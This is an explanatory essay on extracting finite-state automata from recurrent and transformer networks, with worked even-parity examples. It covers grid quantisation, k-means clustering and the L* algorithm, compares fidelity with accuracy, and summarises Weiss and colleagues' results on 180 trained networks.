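# Extracting automata from neural language models: understanding the network or replacing it

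## What is an automaton, and what does it mean to extract one from a neural model?

Extracting an automaton from a trained neural network means building a finite-state machine that matches the network. A finite-state machine, or automaton, reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. Many neural networks also read strings one symbol at a time, but their internal state is a long list of real numbers, and nobody can tell what the numbers stand for by looking at them. Researchers have extracted automata from networks since about 1990, some to explain the network, others to check it for errors or to run the automaton in its place.

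In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled nervous activity with networks of on-off units. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) note in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* that the theory of automata began in part as a discrete model of such networks. Jeffrey Elman's 1990 paper introducing his simple recurrent network connected the two again by comparing the network's internal activations to the states of a finite-state machine, according to Jacobsson (2006) in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*.

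### Languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. A formal language is a finite or infinite set of strings. A formal task has exact rules over strings, and usually involves deciding whether a string belongs to a given language. One example is deciding whether the brackets in a string balance. An easier one is deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s.

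A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states and a transition function δ, which gives the next state for each state and symbol. The DFA begins in the start state and reads a string one symbol at a time, using δ to move to the next state. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise.

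Two states are enough for the even-1s task, E (even so far) and O (odd so far). E is the start state, because the empty string contains zero 1s, which is an even number. It is also the only accepting state. A 0 leaves the machine in its current state, and a 1 moves it to the other state. On the string 1011, the machine goes from E to O at the first 1, stays in O at the 0, returns to E at the second 1 and ends in O at the third. It therefore correctly rejects 1011, which has an odd number of 1s. The machine tracks only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, not the number itself.

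In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) train networks on this task, which they call streaming parity. Their DFA attaches an output to each state (0 for even, 1 for odd), so it gives an answer after every symbol, not only at the end of the string. The states and transitions are the same.

### Equivalent pasts and the smallest automaton

The smallest number of states a machine for a given language can have depends on which strings the machine must distinguish. Two strings are equivalent if they require the same outputs under every possible continuation. One continuation is enough to show that two strings are not equivalent if it turns one of them into a string in the language and the other into a string outside it. Such a continuation is called a "distinguishing extension".

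The even-1s language has exactly two classes of equivalent pasts, which are the strings with an even number of 1s and the strings with an odd number. If two strings are in the same class, any continuation adds the same number of 1s to each, so the totals are still both even or both odd, and no continuation can separate the strings. If they are in different classes, the empty continuation separates them, because only the string with an even number of 1s is in the language.

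John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a DFA for a language exists if and only if the language has finitely many classes of equivalent pasts. The smallest such DFA has one state per class and is unique apart from the names of its states. Languages that have a DFA are called regular. The language of balanced brackets is not regular. Strings of one, two, three or more open brackets are all inequivalent pasts because each needs a different number of closing brackets, so the language has infinitely many classes and no finite set of states can recognize it.

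A DFA can have more states than it needs. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav define two states as equivalent when every continuation is either accepted from both or rejected from both. A DFA is minimal exactly when no two of its states are equivalent, so minimisation merges equivalent states. A standard procedure starts with two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states, and splits a group whenever some symbol takes its members to different groups. When no group can be split further, each group becomes one state.

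### Weighted automata and hidden Markov models

A DFA gives only a yes or a no. A weighted automaton carries numbers on its transitions, and so gives each string a score. It may have several possible runs on the same string. The weight of a run is the product of the weights along it, and the weight of the string is the sum over all its runs, as *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) sets out. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) writes the same thing with matrices: a vector α of initial weights, one matrix for each symbol, and a vector β of final weights. The score of 1011 is then

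α · A₁ · A₀ · A₁ · A₁ · β.

The even-1s DFA is a special case. Let α and β both be (1, 0), where the first entry stands for E and the second for O. Let A₀ leave a vector unchanged and let A₁ swap its two entries. A string with three 1s swaps the entries three times, which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). The product with β is then 0, so the string is rejected. A string with an even number of 1s scores 1 and is accepted.

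With other numbers, the scores become probabilities. Suppose a machine in state E writes a 0 with probability 0.5, writes a 1 with probability 0.3 and stops with probability 0.2, while in O it writes 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each and never stops. It produces 101 with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.015. It never produces 1011, because writing that string leaves it in O, where it cannot stop.

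A hidden Markov model is closely related to an automaton. It moves between states at random with fixed probabilities, and each state emits symbols with its own probabilities. An observer sees only the symbols. These models form a well-known subset of weighted automata, and *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) cites a proof that they are equivalent to automata with probabilities on their transitions. One difference from a DFA that matters for neural networks is that the string so far usually determines only how probable each state is, rather than which state the model is in. The best summary of the past is then a probability distribution over states, called a belief state.

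### Networks that read strings

A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, from one symbol to the next. At every step it combines the old vector with the new symbol to produce a new vector. In Elman's version the network multiplies the old vector and the input by two trained matrices, adds the results together with a constant vector, and passes every entry through a function that squeezes it between −1 and 1. Jacobsson defines recurrent networks and finite-state machines in parallel, part for part:

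| | DFA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | one of finitely many states, q | a vector of real numbers, h |
| Beginning | start state q₀ | initial vector h₀ |
| Update | qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, xₜ) | hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) |
| Output | whether qₜ is an accepting state | a function of hₜ |

Weiss and colleagues treat a recurrent network with a yes-or-no output as a deterministic automaton, possibly with infinitely many states. Conversely, *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) builds a recurrent network from a given weighted automaton. The network's hidden state encodes the automaton's current state and the symbol that led to it.

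Many networks of interest are language models. After each prefix (the part of the string read so far), a language model gives a probability for every possible next symbol rather than a yes-or-no answer. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its symbols in turn and to stopping at the end. The two-state machine that produced 101 with probability 0.015 is a small language model. Two prefixes are equivalent pasts for a language model if it makes the same predictions after both, whatever continuation is added to them. A trained network will rarely give exactly the same probabilities for two different prefixes, so anyone who extracts an automaton from it has to decide how close the probabilities must be for the prefixes to count as equivalent.

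A transformer, the architecture of most current large language models, carries no single state from step to step. The string passes through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on the activations of earlier positions. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out that if a new state depends on the old state and the new symbol, it has to be represented in a higher layer than the old one, so enough updates will use up all the layers.

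Some tasks allow a way around the limit. To decide the even-1s task, a transformer could in principle collect all the 1s at once and compute the parity of their number, without passing through E and O. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) states the contrast with recurrent networks formally. A recurrent network has a standard way to simulate an automaton because it applies its update once for every symbol. A typical transformer has far fewer layers than the string has symbols, so it is much less obvious how it could do the same. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) still describes a transformer as recurrent, with a hidden state that grows without limit. But if the state gets larger with every symbol, prefixes of different lengths can never have the same raw state, so the search for a finite automaton has to begin somewhere else.

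### The four steps of extraction

For recurrent networks Jacobsson found that the extraction algorithms had four ingredients in common, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) gives nearly the same recipe:

1. Divide the space of hidden states into finitely many regions, and treat each region as one state. This is quantisation.
2. Run the network on many strings, and note the region and the output after every symbol.
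3. Record which region each symbol leads to from each region. These are the transitions.
4. Minimise the resulting automaton. (Not every algorithm does this.)

The methods differ mainly in how they choose the regions and the strings.

An invented network for the even-1s task shows the steps at work. Its hidden state has two coordinates. The first is low after an even number of 1s and high after an odd number, and it alone decides the answer. The second is high if the last symbol was a 1 and low otherwise; it has no influence on the first. A cut at 0.5 in each coordinate gives four regions. On 1011 the network passes through these hidden states:

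| Prefix | Hidden state | Region | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | (0.1, 0.1) | A | accept |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.8) | B | reject |
| 10 | (0.8, 0.2) | C | reject |
| 101 | (0.2, 0.9) | D | accept |
| 1011 | (0.9, 0.9) | B | reject |

The hidden states after 1 and after 1011 are different vectors in the same region, so quantisation maps them to one state. The string 1011 gives four transitions: A to B on a 1, B to C on a 0, C to D on a 1 and D to B on a 1. The strings 0, 11, 100 and 110 give the other four. From A or D, a 0 leads to A and a 1 leads to B. From B or C, a 0 leads to C and a 1 leads to D.

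Minimisation starts with two groups, the accepting states {A, D} and the rejecting states {B, C}. A 0 takes each state to a state in the same group, and a 1 takes it to a state in the other group. Neither group needs to be split, so the four states merge into two, giving the machine with states E and O.

A poor division of the space causes trouble at the third step. Suppose a researcher had split the upper half of the space but left A and C together as one region. A 1 would then lead from this region to B when the prefix was empty, and to D when the prefix was 10. Jacobsson points out that a deterministic network can look random in this way when the vectors are hidden. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to count the cases and keep the most frequent transition. This produces a DFA, but one that is wrong about the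 less frequent cases. Weiss and colleagues note that an older method, which follows one sample vector from each region, is guaranteed to produce a DFA from any network and any finite division. So extracting an automaton is not, by itself, evidence that the network works like one.

Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network with 100 units on the same task, using all strings up to length 10, and extracted an automaton at every stage of training. They treated each hidden state as a state of the automaton, rather than each region of a grid, so two strings shared a state when the network gave them the same vector. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string. Once the network fitted the training data, states began to merge until the automaton was finite. At that point the network also became correct on much longer strings, tested up to length 10,000.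 All 103,460 pairs that merged were equivalent pasts, but many other equivalent pasts stayed separate, so the final automaton had far more than two states. Minimisation reduced it to the machine with E and O, which gives the same answers but doesn't show which pasts this network kept separate.

Researchers can also examine activations without building an automaton. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a probe's success shows that the information is present, not that the network depends on it. In an intervention, researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the variant that *PatchLens* (2026) explains, the new value comes from a run on a different input. In the invented network, a probe could read the last symbol off the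 second coordinate without error. Yet overwriting that coordinate would leave every later answer the same, whereas moving the first coordinate from low to high would reverse them all.

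## What goals can an extracted automaton serve?

An extracted automaton can replace the network or help researchers understand it. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) separated these two uses. An engineer can use a recurrent network to obtain a finite-state machine and then discard the network, so how the network worked inside may not matter. Kolen doubted that extracted automata could help researchers understand how a recurrent network works, because its states vary continuously, and he recommended studying such networks as dynamical systems instead.

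He compared the engineering route to linear programming, where the possible solutions fill a many-sided solid, and some algorithms follow its edges while others cut through its interior. Algorithms that learn automata directly search only among automata, whereas training a network searches a continuous space of mechanisms, and extraction then turns the trained network into an automaton. But tractable algorithms for learning regular languages already existed, as Kolen pointed out, so anyone who trains a network first needs a reason. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives the reason that neural networks are more accurate than other learning methods on some problems. Where they are not, he argues, the engineer should use the better method.

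### Jacobsson's four goals

In his 2006 thesis, Jacobsson lists four reasons for extracting a model from a network:

- **A model of the domain.** The researcher wants the rules behind the data, such as the grammar that generated a set of strings. The network is only a tool for finding them.
- **An explanation of the network.**
- **Verification.** The researcher checks whether the network meets stated requirements, which might make it acceptable in safety-critical uses.
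- **Better networks.** The researcher looks for errors in order to improve the architecture.

Jacobsson assigns accuracy as the criterion when the goal is a domain model, because the rules should then be as good as possible at the task. He expects fidelity to matter more for the other three goals. A method that maximises accuracy may return an automaton that does the task better than the network and therefore hides the faults an analyst is looking for. He compares the faulty network to a sick patient, whose doctor would gain little from an instrument that described the patient as perfectly healthy.

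Fidelity is also useful for analysis because it doesn't require a task with right and wrong answers. A researcher can measure how well a model mimics any system, even one that isn't supposed to achieve anything. Jacobsson also allows that readability or the amount of computation required may sometimes matter more than accuracy or fidelity.

To find errors, he suggests marking the automaton states involved in them. Training could then perhaps change the network's weights only in the situations those states identify. This can work only if the automaton makes the same mistakes as the network. Yet many of the papers he reviewed treated accuracy as the most important quality of the extracted rules.

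### Accuracy against fidelity

The usual list of qualities comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. It was made for rules of any kind, and it applies to automata as follows:

- **Accuracy** is the share of test strings that the automaton classifies correctly.
- **Fidelity** is the share of test strings on which the automaton gives the same answer as the network.
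- **Consistency** is the extent to which separate networks trained on the same task yield equivalent automata.
- **Comprehensibility** is how easily a person can read the result. Zhou measures it for if-then rules by counting the rules and the conditions in each. For an automaton, the natural counterpart is the number of states and transitions.

Zhou writes accuracy and fidelity as probabilities. Let x be a string drawn at random from the test set, h(x) its correct answer, N(x) the network's answer and M(x) the automaton's answer. Then

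accuracy = 1 − P(M(x) ≠ h(x))

fidelity = 1 − P(M(x) ≠ N(x)).

Suppose a network is wrong on 10 of 1,000 test strings, and three methods each extract an automaton from it. Automaton A is right on every string. Automaton B matches the network on every string. Automaton C repeats the network's 10 errors and makes 10 more.

| Automaton | Network errors copied | New errors | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
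| A | 0 | 0 | 100% | 99% |
| B | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 98% | 99% |

A is the best choice for modeling the domain or replacing the network, but B is the best for explaining the network or finding its errors, because A makes none of the network's 10 mistakes. The choice matters most for verification. Suppose the network must never accept a string with an odd number of 1s, and its 10 errors are such strings. A then passes the check although the network fails it. A and C have the same fidelity, yet A is the best of the three at the task and C is the worst, so an engineer can't choose an automaton by its fidelity score.

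The table also shows why accuracy and fidelity are hard to tell apart when the network is nearly perfect. On the 990 strings that the network gets right, agreeing with the network is the same as being correct. Only the other 10 strings can make accuracy and fidelity differ, by at most one percentage point. In general, the gap can't exceed the network's error rate. If the network had erred on 300 of the 1,000 strings, a perfectly accurate automaton would have had a fidelity of only 70%. Jacobsson found no study that had tested the fidelity of the extracted rules separately from their accuracy, and he noted that researchers tended to work with networks that were already good at their task.

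When a network misclassifies a string, an extracted automaton can either reproduce the error, which favors fidelity, or correct it, which favors accuracy. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. In his own work, one setting of an algorithm gave rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another gave the reverse. He distinguishes rule extraction *using* neural networks, which aims at an accurate and readable system, from rule extraction *for* neural networks, which aims at understanding them. He would drop fidelity as a criterion for the first and accuracy for the second. Zhou writes mainly about if-then rules but expects most of the argument to apply to other kinds, and he counts work on extracting DFAs among the studies influenced by an emphasis on fidelity.

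A compromise is always possible. An automaton that copied five of the ten errors and corrected the other five would score 99.5% on both measures, but it would be a worse replacement than A and would hide half of what an analyst needs to know. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agrees with Zhou that there is no coherent halfway point between the two aims.

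Bewley found the aims still confused in work on agents, which are systems that act repeatedly in an environment. In one of his examples, from 2020, researchers trained decision trees to imitate programs that drove a simulated car. The largest trees made the same choices as the programs in more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Such a gap can arise for several reasons, one being that each action changes the situation for the next, so a small disagreement can lead the imitator into situations the original never met. An automaton that generates text can have the same problem, because every symbol it writes becomes part of the string it continues.

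More recent evidence comes from regression, where a model predicts a quantity instead of choosing between yes and no. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78, but the linear model fitted to the network scored only 0.67.

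In a second experiment, on house prices, the linear copy matched the network about equally well on middle-income and high-income districts. It predicted prices worse than the network did in the middle-income districts but better in the high-income ones, which were missing from the training data. Because the copy was linear, the sizes of these gaps don't indicate how large they would be for an automaton. But with an automaton too, we can't tell from a fidelity score whether the copy is better or worse than the original at the task.

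### Behavioural and representational claims

"Explaining the network" can mean describing which outputs it gives to which inputs (a behavioural claim) or how its activations carry and update state (a representational claim). Fidelity compares the automaton's outputs with the network's, so even perfect fidelity establishes only the behavioural claim.

The invented network for the even-1s task records both the parity of the 1s and the last symbol in its hidden state. Quantisation gave an automaton with four states, and minimisation reduced it to two. Both automata agree with the network on every string, so both have a fidelity of 100%. But only the four-state automaton describes the network's memory correctly, because the two-state automaton doesn't keep the last symbol. No test of the network's answers could have shown this. Anyone can also produce as many other automata with the same answers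 as they wish by splitting a state into copies that behave alike.

How a researcher builds an automaton affects which claims it can support. Van Rossem and Saxe used the network's activation vectors as states, so their automaton was a claim about the network's representations. An automaton inferred only from the network's answers would not have this link to the activations, however well it predicted those answers.

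Real networks have also departed from the expected automaton. Around 1990, several researchers trained recurrent networks on strings from small finite-state machines and grouped the hidden states by similarity. The groups often seemed to match the states of the machine that had produced the strings. But Jacobsson reports that some networks, including ones studied in 1991, did the task successfully with a different representation, in which no groups corresponded directly to those states. He suspects that the choice of tasks biased the field, because researchers who generate data with a finite-state machine are likely to look for that machine inside the network.

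Only some goals require a representational claim. Using the automaton as a model of the domain requires no claim about the network. Verification requires only a behavioural claim if the requirement concerns outputs, such as that the network must never accept certain strings. Listing the network's errors also requires only a behavioural claim, but repairing an error by changing a particular part of the network requires knowing what that part does. Explanation requires only a behavioural claim if the aim is to predict the network's answers. If the aim is to learn how the network reaches them, it requires evidence from the activations, such as the results of an intervention.

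### Automata too large to read

A more faithful automaton may have to be larger, eventually too large for anyone to read. Jacobsson argues that it can still be useful as a "proxy for queries", meaning that researchers query the model instead of the system it describes. His example is a simulation of hot plasma with millions of variables. No physicist could understand all of it, but a physicist can use it to test whether a given magnetic field will keep the plasma stable and get an answer that makes sense.

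The advantage of an extracted automaton over the network is that it has finitely many states, so a computer can check a property for all strings at once. Test runs on the network can't do this, because there are infinitely many strings to try. Suppose an extracted automaton has 50,000 states, and the requirement is that the network never accept a string with two 1s in a row. A three-state DFA recognises the strings that contain two 1s in a row. A computer can run both machines on the same input and track the pair of states they are in. There are at most 150,000 pairs, and a search through them shows whether any string leads both machines to accept, without anyone having to read the automaton.

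The search checks only the automaton, however. If it finds a forbidden string that the automaton accepts, the researcher can run the network on that string to see whether it accepts too. If the search finds none, the network may still accept a forbidden string, and neither a single run nor a high fidelity score on a sample can rule that out. Bewley raises a similar doubt about a 2018 study in which researchers trained a decision tree to imitate an agent, then analysed the tree to draw conclusions about the agent's stability. They had trained the tree on situations that the tree itself reached, which may differ from those the agent would meet.

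Jacobsson admits that answers from the model may be wrong if it is inaccurate. In the automata his method extracts, a transition seen once looks the same as one seen a thousand times, and a transition that never occurred in the data is missing. He therefore wants models that mark which parts rest on little data, so that a program can collect more from the network. He expects each repair to make the model larger. He also admits that some of the most important questions, or their answers, may be too complex for people to understand, in which case the proxy only postpones the problem.

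His view is convincing for verification, where the question is precise and the answer is yes or no. It is less convincing for explanation, because a researcher has to know what to ask, and correct answers may not add up to an understanding of the network. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, offer a partial remedy by explaining one decision at a time. One of their two kinds of explanation is a minimal set of positions in the string whose symbols guarantee the result, whatever symbols are in the other positions. The other is a minimal set of positions where changing the symbols can reverse the result. In one example, the automaton rejects the string accc. The first two letters are enough to explain this, because the automaton rejects every four-letter string that begins with ac. If the first letter were changed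 to b, the automaton would accept the string.

They prove that some languages need a DFA with at least 2ⁿ states even though every such explanation stays below a fixed length. A standard example of a language with a huge DFA is the set of strings of 0s and 1s whose twentieth symbol from the end is a 1. The DFA needs a separate state for each possible combination of the last 20 symbols, or 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, but a single position explains its decision on any string of at least 20 symbols. By contrast, the even-1s language has a two-state automaton, but changing any symbol of a string reverses the answer, so the only explanation of this kind is the entire string.

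An explanation of this kind also covers many strings. If ac explains why the automaton rejects accc, then the automaton rejects every four-letter string beginning with ac. If the automaton was extracted from a network, the explanation holds for the network only if the network also rejects all of those strings.

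## How are automata extracted, and how far does each method look inside the network?

Some extraction methods build every state of the automaton from the network's hidden states, while others use only the network's outputs. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle use the term "translucency" for how far a method looks inside the network. When Jacobsson reviewed the work on recurrent networks in 2006, all but one of the algorithms used the hidden states. The exception treated the network as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. A later method, query learning, infers the automaton from the network's outputs and uses hidden states only to look for mistakes in the automaton.

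### Grid quantisation

The oldest method lays a grid over the space of hidden states. Lee Giles and his co-workers used it from 1991, and Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined the quality of the automata it yields. If the hidden state has d entries, the method cuts the range of each entry into q equal intervals, which gives qᵈ regions. A search then builds the automaton:

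1. Take the network's initial hidden state. Its region is the start state.
2. From this vector, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet and note the region of each new hidden state.
3. If a region is new, keep the vector that reached it. The network's answer for that vector decides whether the state accepts. Repeat step 2 from there.
4. If the search has visited the region before, record the transition and go no further along that path.
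5. When no new regions appear, minimise the automaton.

On the invented network for the even-1s task, with each coordinate cut at 0.5, the search visits regions A, B, C and D. It ends after eight steps of the network, two from each region. When a search finishes, no transitions are missing.

Because one vector stands for its whole region, the method needs all the vectors in a region to behave alike. According to Weiss and colleagues, Omlin and Giles expected this because they had observed that the hidden states of trained networks gather in small areas, and they assumed that similar hidden states lead to similar hidden states after the next symbol. But a region can still contain some vectors that the network accepts and others that it rejects. Jacobsson gives a small example of this, in which the method treats every vector in the region like the first one the search reached.

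A finer grid makes such mixtures less likely, but the number of regions grows very fast:

| | d = 8 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 2 | 256 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| q = 3 | 6,561 | about 7.2 × 10²³ |

At a million regions a second, a program would need about 36 years to process 2⁵⁰ regions. In practice, a network visits only a small part of the grid, but that part can still be too large to search. Omlin and Giles demonstrated the method on networks with eight hidden values.

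Omlin and Giles suggested starting with q = 2 and raising q until the automaton classifies the whole training set correctly. This tests the automaton's accuracy rather than its fidelity to the network, so it rules out any automaton that copies the network's error on a training string. They acknowledge that the same network can yield different automata that all pass this test.

### k-means clustering

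The k-means algorithm chooses regions based on where the hidden states lie. A researcher runs the network on a sample of strings, collects the hidden states and chooses a number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each hidden state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the hidden states assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each region consists of the points nearest to one centre, so there are k regions however many entries the hidden state has.

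Zeng and colleagues used k-means clustering to extract automata in 1993, and searched for transitions from the cluster centres. Others recorded only the transitions that occurred on their sample strings, which can leave some transitions missing. Jacobsson describes a 1998 repair that sends every missing transition to an added "rescue state", so the automaton can continue reading.

Clustering treats hidden states that are close together as equivalent pasts, which can go wrong, as the invented network shows. When k-means is applied to the network's five hidden states from the run on 1011, with k = 2, the right number of states for the task, it tries to minimise the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres. Grouping by the first coordinate, which decides the answer, gives a total of 0.62. Grouping by the second, which records whether the last symbol was a 1, gives 0.58, the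 lowest possible total. The best clustering therefore has one region for strings that end in 1 and another for the rest. The automaton that a search builds from these regions accepts every string that doesn't end in 1, and it agrees with the network on exactly half of the strings of any length from two upwards.

With k = 4 the best clustering separates A, B, C and D again, and minimisation then gives the correct machine. But the algorithm cannot detect that k = 2 was too small, so the researcher has to try several values, compare each automaton with the network, and keep the best.

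### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin published the L* algorithm in 1987 as a way to learn a regular language from a teacher, which may be a person or a program. The learner can ask whether a given string is in the language (a membership query) or whether a proposed automaton is correct (an equivalence query). If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

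L* keeps the answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. Each entry records whether the prefix followed by the continuation is in the language. The upper part of the table holds prefixes that represent states, and the lower part holds those prefixes extended by one symbol, which give the transitions. L* treats two prefixes with identical rows as equivalent until a later answer shows a difference between their rows.

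For the even-1s language, the table begins with the empty string as its only upper prefix and its only continuation. The teacher accepts the empty string, accepts 0 and rejects 1. No upper row matches the row for 1, so L* moves 1 to the upper part and asks about 10 and 11:

| Part | Prefix | Answer | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | accept | E |
| Upper | 1 | reject | O |
| Lower | 0 | accept | E |
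| Lower | 10 | reject | O |
| Lower | 11 | accept | E |

Every lower row now matches an upper row, so L* can build an automaton from the table. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 switches it between E and O. The teacher confirms that this automaton is correct, and L* finishes after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

A counterexample is necessary when the language has more states than the first table reveals. Suppose a string is in the language when its number of 1s is a multiple of three. The teacher accepts the empty string and 0, and rejects 1, 10 and 11. L* proposes a two-state automaton that rejects every string containing a 1, and the teacher can reply with the counterexample 111. L* adds 1, 11 and 111 to the upper part of the table. The rows for 1 and 11 are the same, but the teacher rejects 11 and accepts 111, so adding a 1 to each prefix gives different results.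 L* therefore adds the continuation 1 as a second column. This distinguishing extension makes the rows for 1 and 11 differ, which produces the third state.

If the language is regular and the teacher is always right, L* returns the smallest DFA. It runs in time polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

### Using the network as the teacher

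Weiss and colleagues applied L* to recurrent networks in 2018 and published an extended version in 2022. Their method answers a membership query by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are much harder because they concern infinitely many strings. *Recurrent Neural Language Models and Weighted Automata* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2021) reports a proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether a network and an automaton are equivalent. The proof applies to recurrent language models that use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and it holds even for deterministic automata with probabilities.

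Weiss and colleagues settle for an approximate answer. Their program keeps a coarse division of the hidden states, which starts as a single region. It explores this division with the same search that grid quantisation uses, and follows L*'s proposed automaton in parallel. Two kinds of conflict can arise:

- The network and the proposed automaton give different answers for the string that the search has reached. The string is then a counterexample, and L* receives it.
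- Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. L* only proposes minimal automata, so some continuation leads to acceptance from one of the states and rejection from the other. The program appends the continuation to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network contradicts the proposed automaton on either string, L* receives that string as a counterexample. If the network agrees with it on both, the region is too coarse, and the program splits it in two.

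To split a region, the program trains a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. The search then resumes, and if it finishes without a conflict, the program accepts the proposed automaton.

In the invented network, the empty string and the string 1 both fall into the single starting region, but they lead to different states, E and O, in L*'s proposal. The network accepts the first string and rejects the second, as the proposal does, so the division into regions is wrong. The program splits the region halfway between the two hidden states, which leaves C and D on the same side as B. The string 11, which leads to D, then causes another conflict, and a second split separates D from B and C. No further conflict occurs, and the program returns the two-state machine. The network's memory has four combinations of parity and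 last symbol, but the final division has three regions and the automaton has two states. The hidden states helped to test the automaton, but its states came from L*.

Starting from one region is risky because a division that is too coarse may reveal no conflict. Weiss and colleagues therefore made a large first split, across ten entries of the hidden state, and for most languages tried 100 random short strings before accepting an automaton. Without both precautions, the program usually accepted L*'s first proposal. Most of the resulting automata had about two states, and they agreed with their networks on only 54% to 75% of the test strings.

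### The three methods on 180 networks

To compare the methods, Weiss and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs, ten each with 3 symbols and 5 states, 5 symbols and 5 states, and 3 symbols and 10 states. They trained six networks on each DFA, for a total of 180. Half were LSTMs and half were GRUs, two kinds of recurrent network with trained gates that control how much of the old hidden state the network keeps at each step. The networks had two layers and 50, 100 or 500 units. The researchers measured fidelity on 1,000 random strings at each of several lengths.

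The grid method could not finish within its 500-second limit on many of the networks, even with q = 2, so Weiss and colleagues allowed automata with missing transitions. They reported coverage, the share of strings that an automaton can read to the end, and measured fidelity only on those strings. For k-means, they collected 5,000 hidden states from each network, tried seven values of k from 1 to 31, and kept the automaton that agreed best with the network on a test set. L* ran for up to 30 seconds, then returned the latest automaton it had proposed.

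These are the averages for the ten LSTMs with 50 units that learned from 10-state DFAs over 3 symbols:

| | L* with refined regions | Grid, q = 2 | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 67.8 | 77,538 | 6.4 |
| Time | 31 s | 435 s | 53 s |
| Fidelity, length 10 | 92% | 98% | 67% |
| Coverage, length 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fidelity, length 1,000 | 88% | 94% of covered strings | 67% |
| Coverage, length 1,000 | 100% | 31% | 100% |

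The grid has the highest fidelity in the table, but its figure for long strings is misleading. Of 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols, the grid's automata could read about 310 and matched the network on about 290, while the automata from L* matched it on about 880. Weiss and colleagues also suspect the grid was so fine that each hidden state the search reached had its own region. Such an automaton largely records the search, so it agrees with the network on the parts the search explored.

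This was the hardest setting for L*. The networks averaged only 91% accuracy, so the languages they had learned were not the 10-state languages of their training data, and most runs of L* ended at the time limit. The LSTMs with 500 units learned the same kind of language almost perfectly. L* took 16 seconds to extract automata from them, and these automata averaged 10 states and agreed with the networks on all the test strings. k-means took 251 seconds and reached 89% to 93% agreement. The grid's automata could not read any string of length 50 or more.

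k-means did much better on GRUs. On those that had learned 5-state languages it reached at least 99%, about as good as L*. Weiss and colleagues left the difference between LSTMs and GRUs unexplained. So the success of clustering depends on the kind of network as well as on the language.

L* has trouble with networks that have learned their task imperfectly, because it doesn't tolerate noise and every irregularity in the network's answers can make it add states. In a harder test, with 10 symbols and 10 states, Weiss and colleagues raised the time limit for LSTMs with 50 units from 50 to 1,000 seconds. The average automaton grew from 116 to 810 states, but fidelity on strings of length 10 rose only from 84% to 89%. They attribute such growth to what the network has learned, since L* adds states only when the answers require them. They found irregularities even in networks with perfect test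 scores.

### Learning from answers alone

A teacher for L* can also work without access to hidden states. In 2018, Mayr and Yovine proposed answering equivalence queries by testing random strings, which works for any network, including a transformer. If an automaton disagrees with the network on more than 1% of strings, the chance that 300 random strings all miss the disagreement is below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The guarantee covers only strings drawn the same way as the test strings.

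Random strings are enough to extract automata for easy languages. The seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1, have DFAs with at most five states. Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven from trained networks using only random strings, in about 10 seconds each. With the refined regions, extraction took less than one second.

Random testing did worse than the refined regions on balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z. A random string of four symbols from this 28-symbol alphabet is (()) only once in 614,656 draws. In 400 seconds, L* with random testing produced automata that handled brackets nested two deep for a GRU and three deep for an LSTM. With the refined regions, it reached a depth of eight for both. The final automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of their training strings with the regions, against 87% for the GRU and 94% for the LSTM with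 random testing. The hidden states helped here because they led the search to strings that random testing almost never tries.

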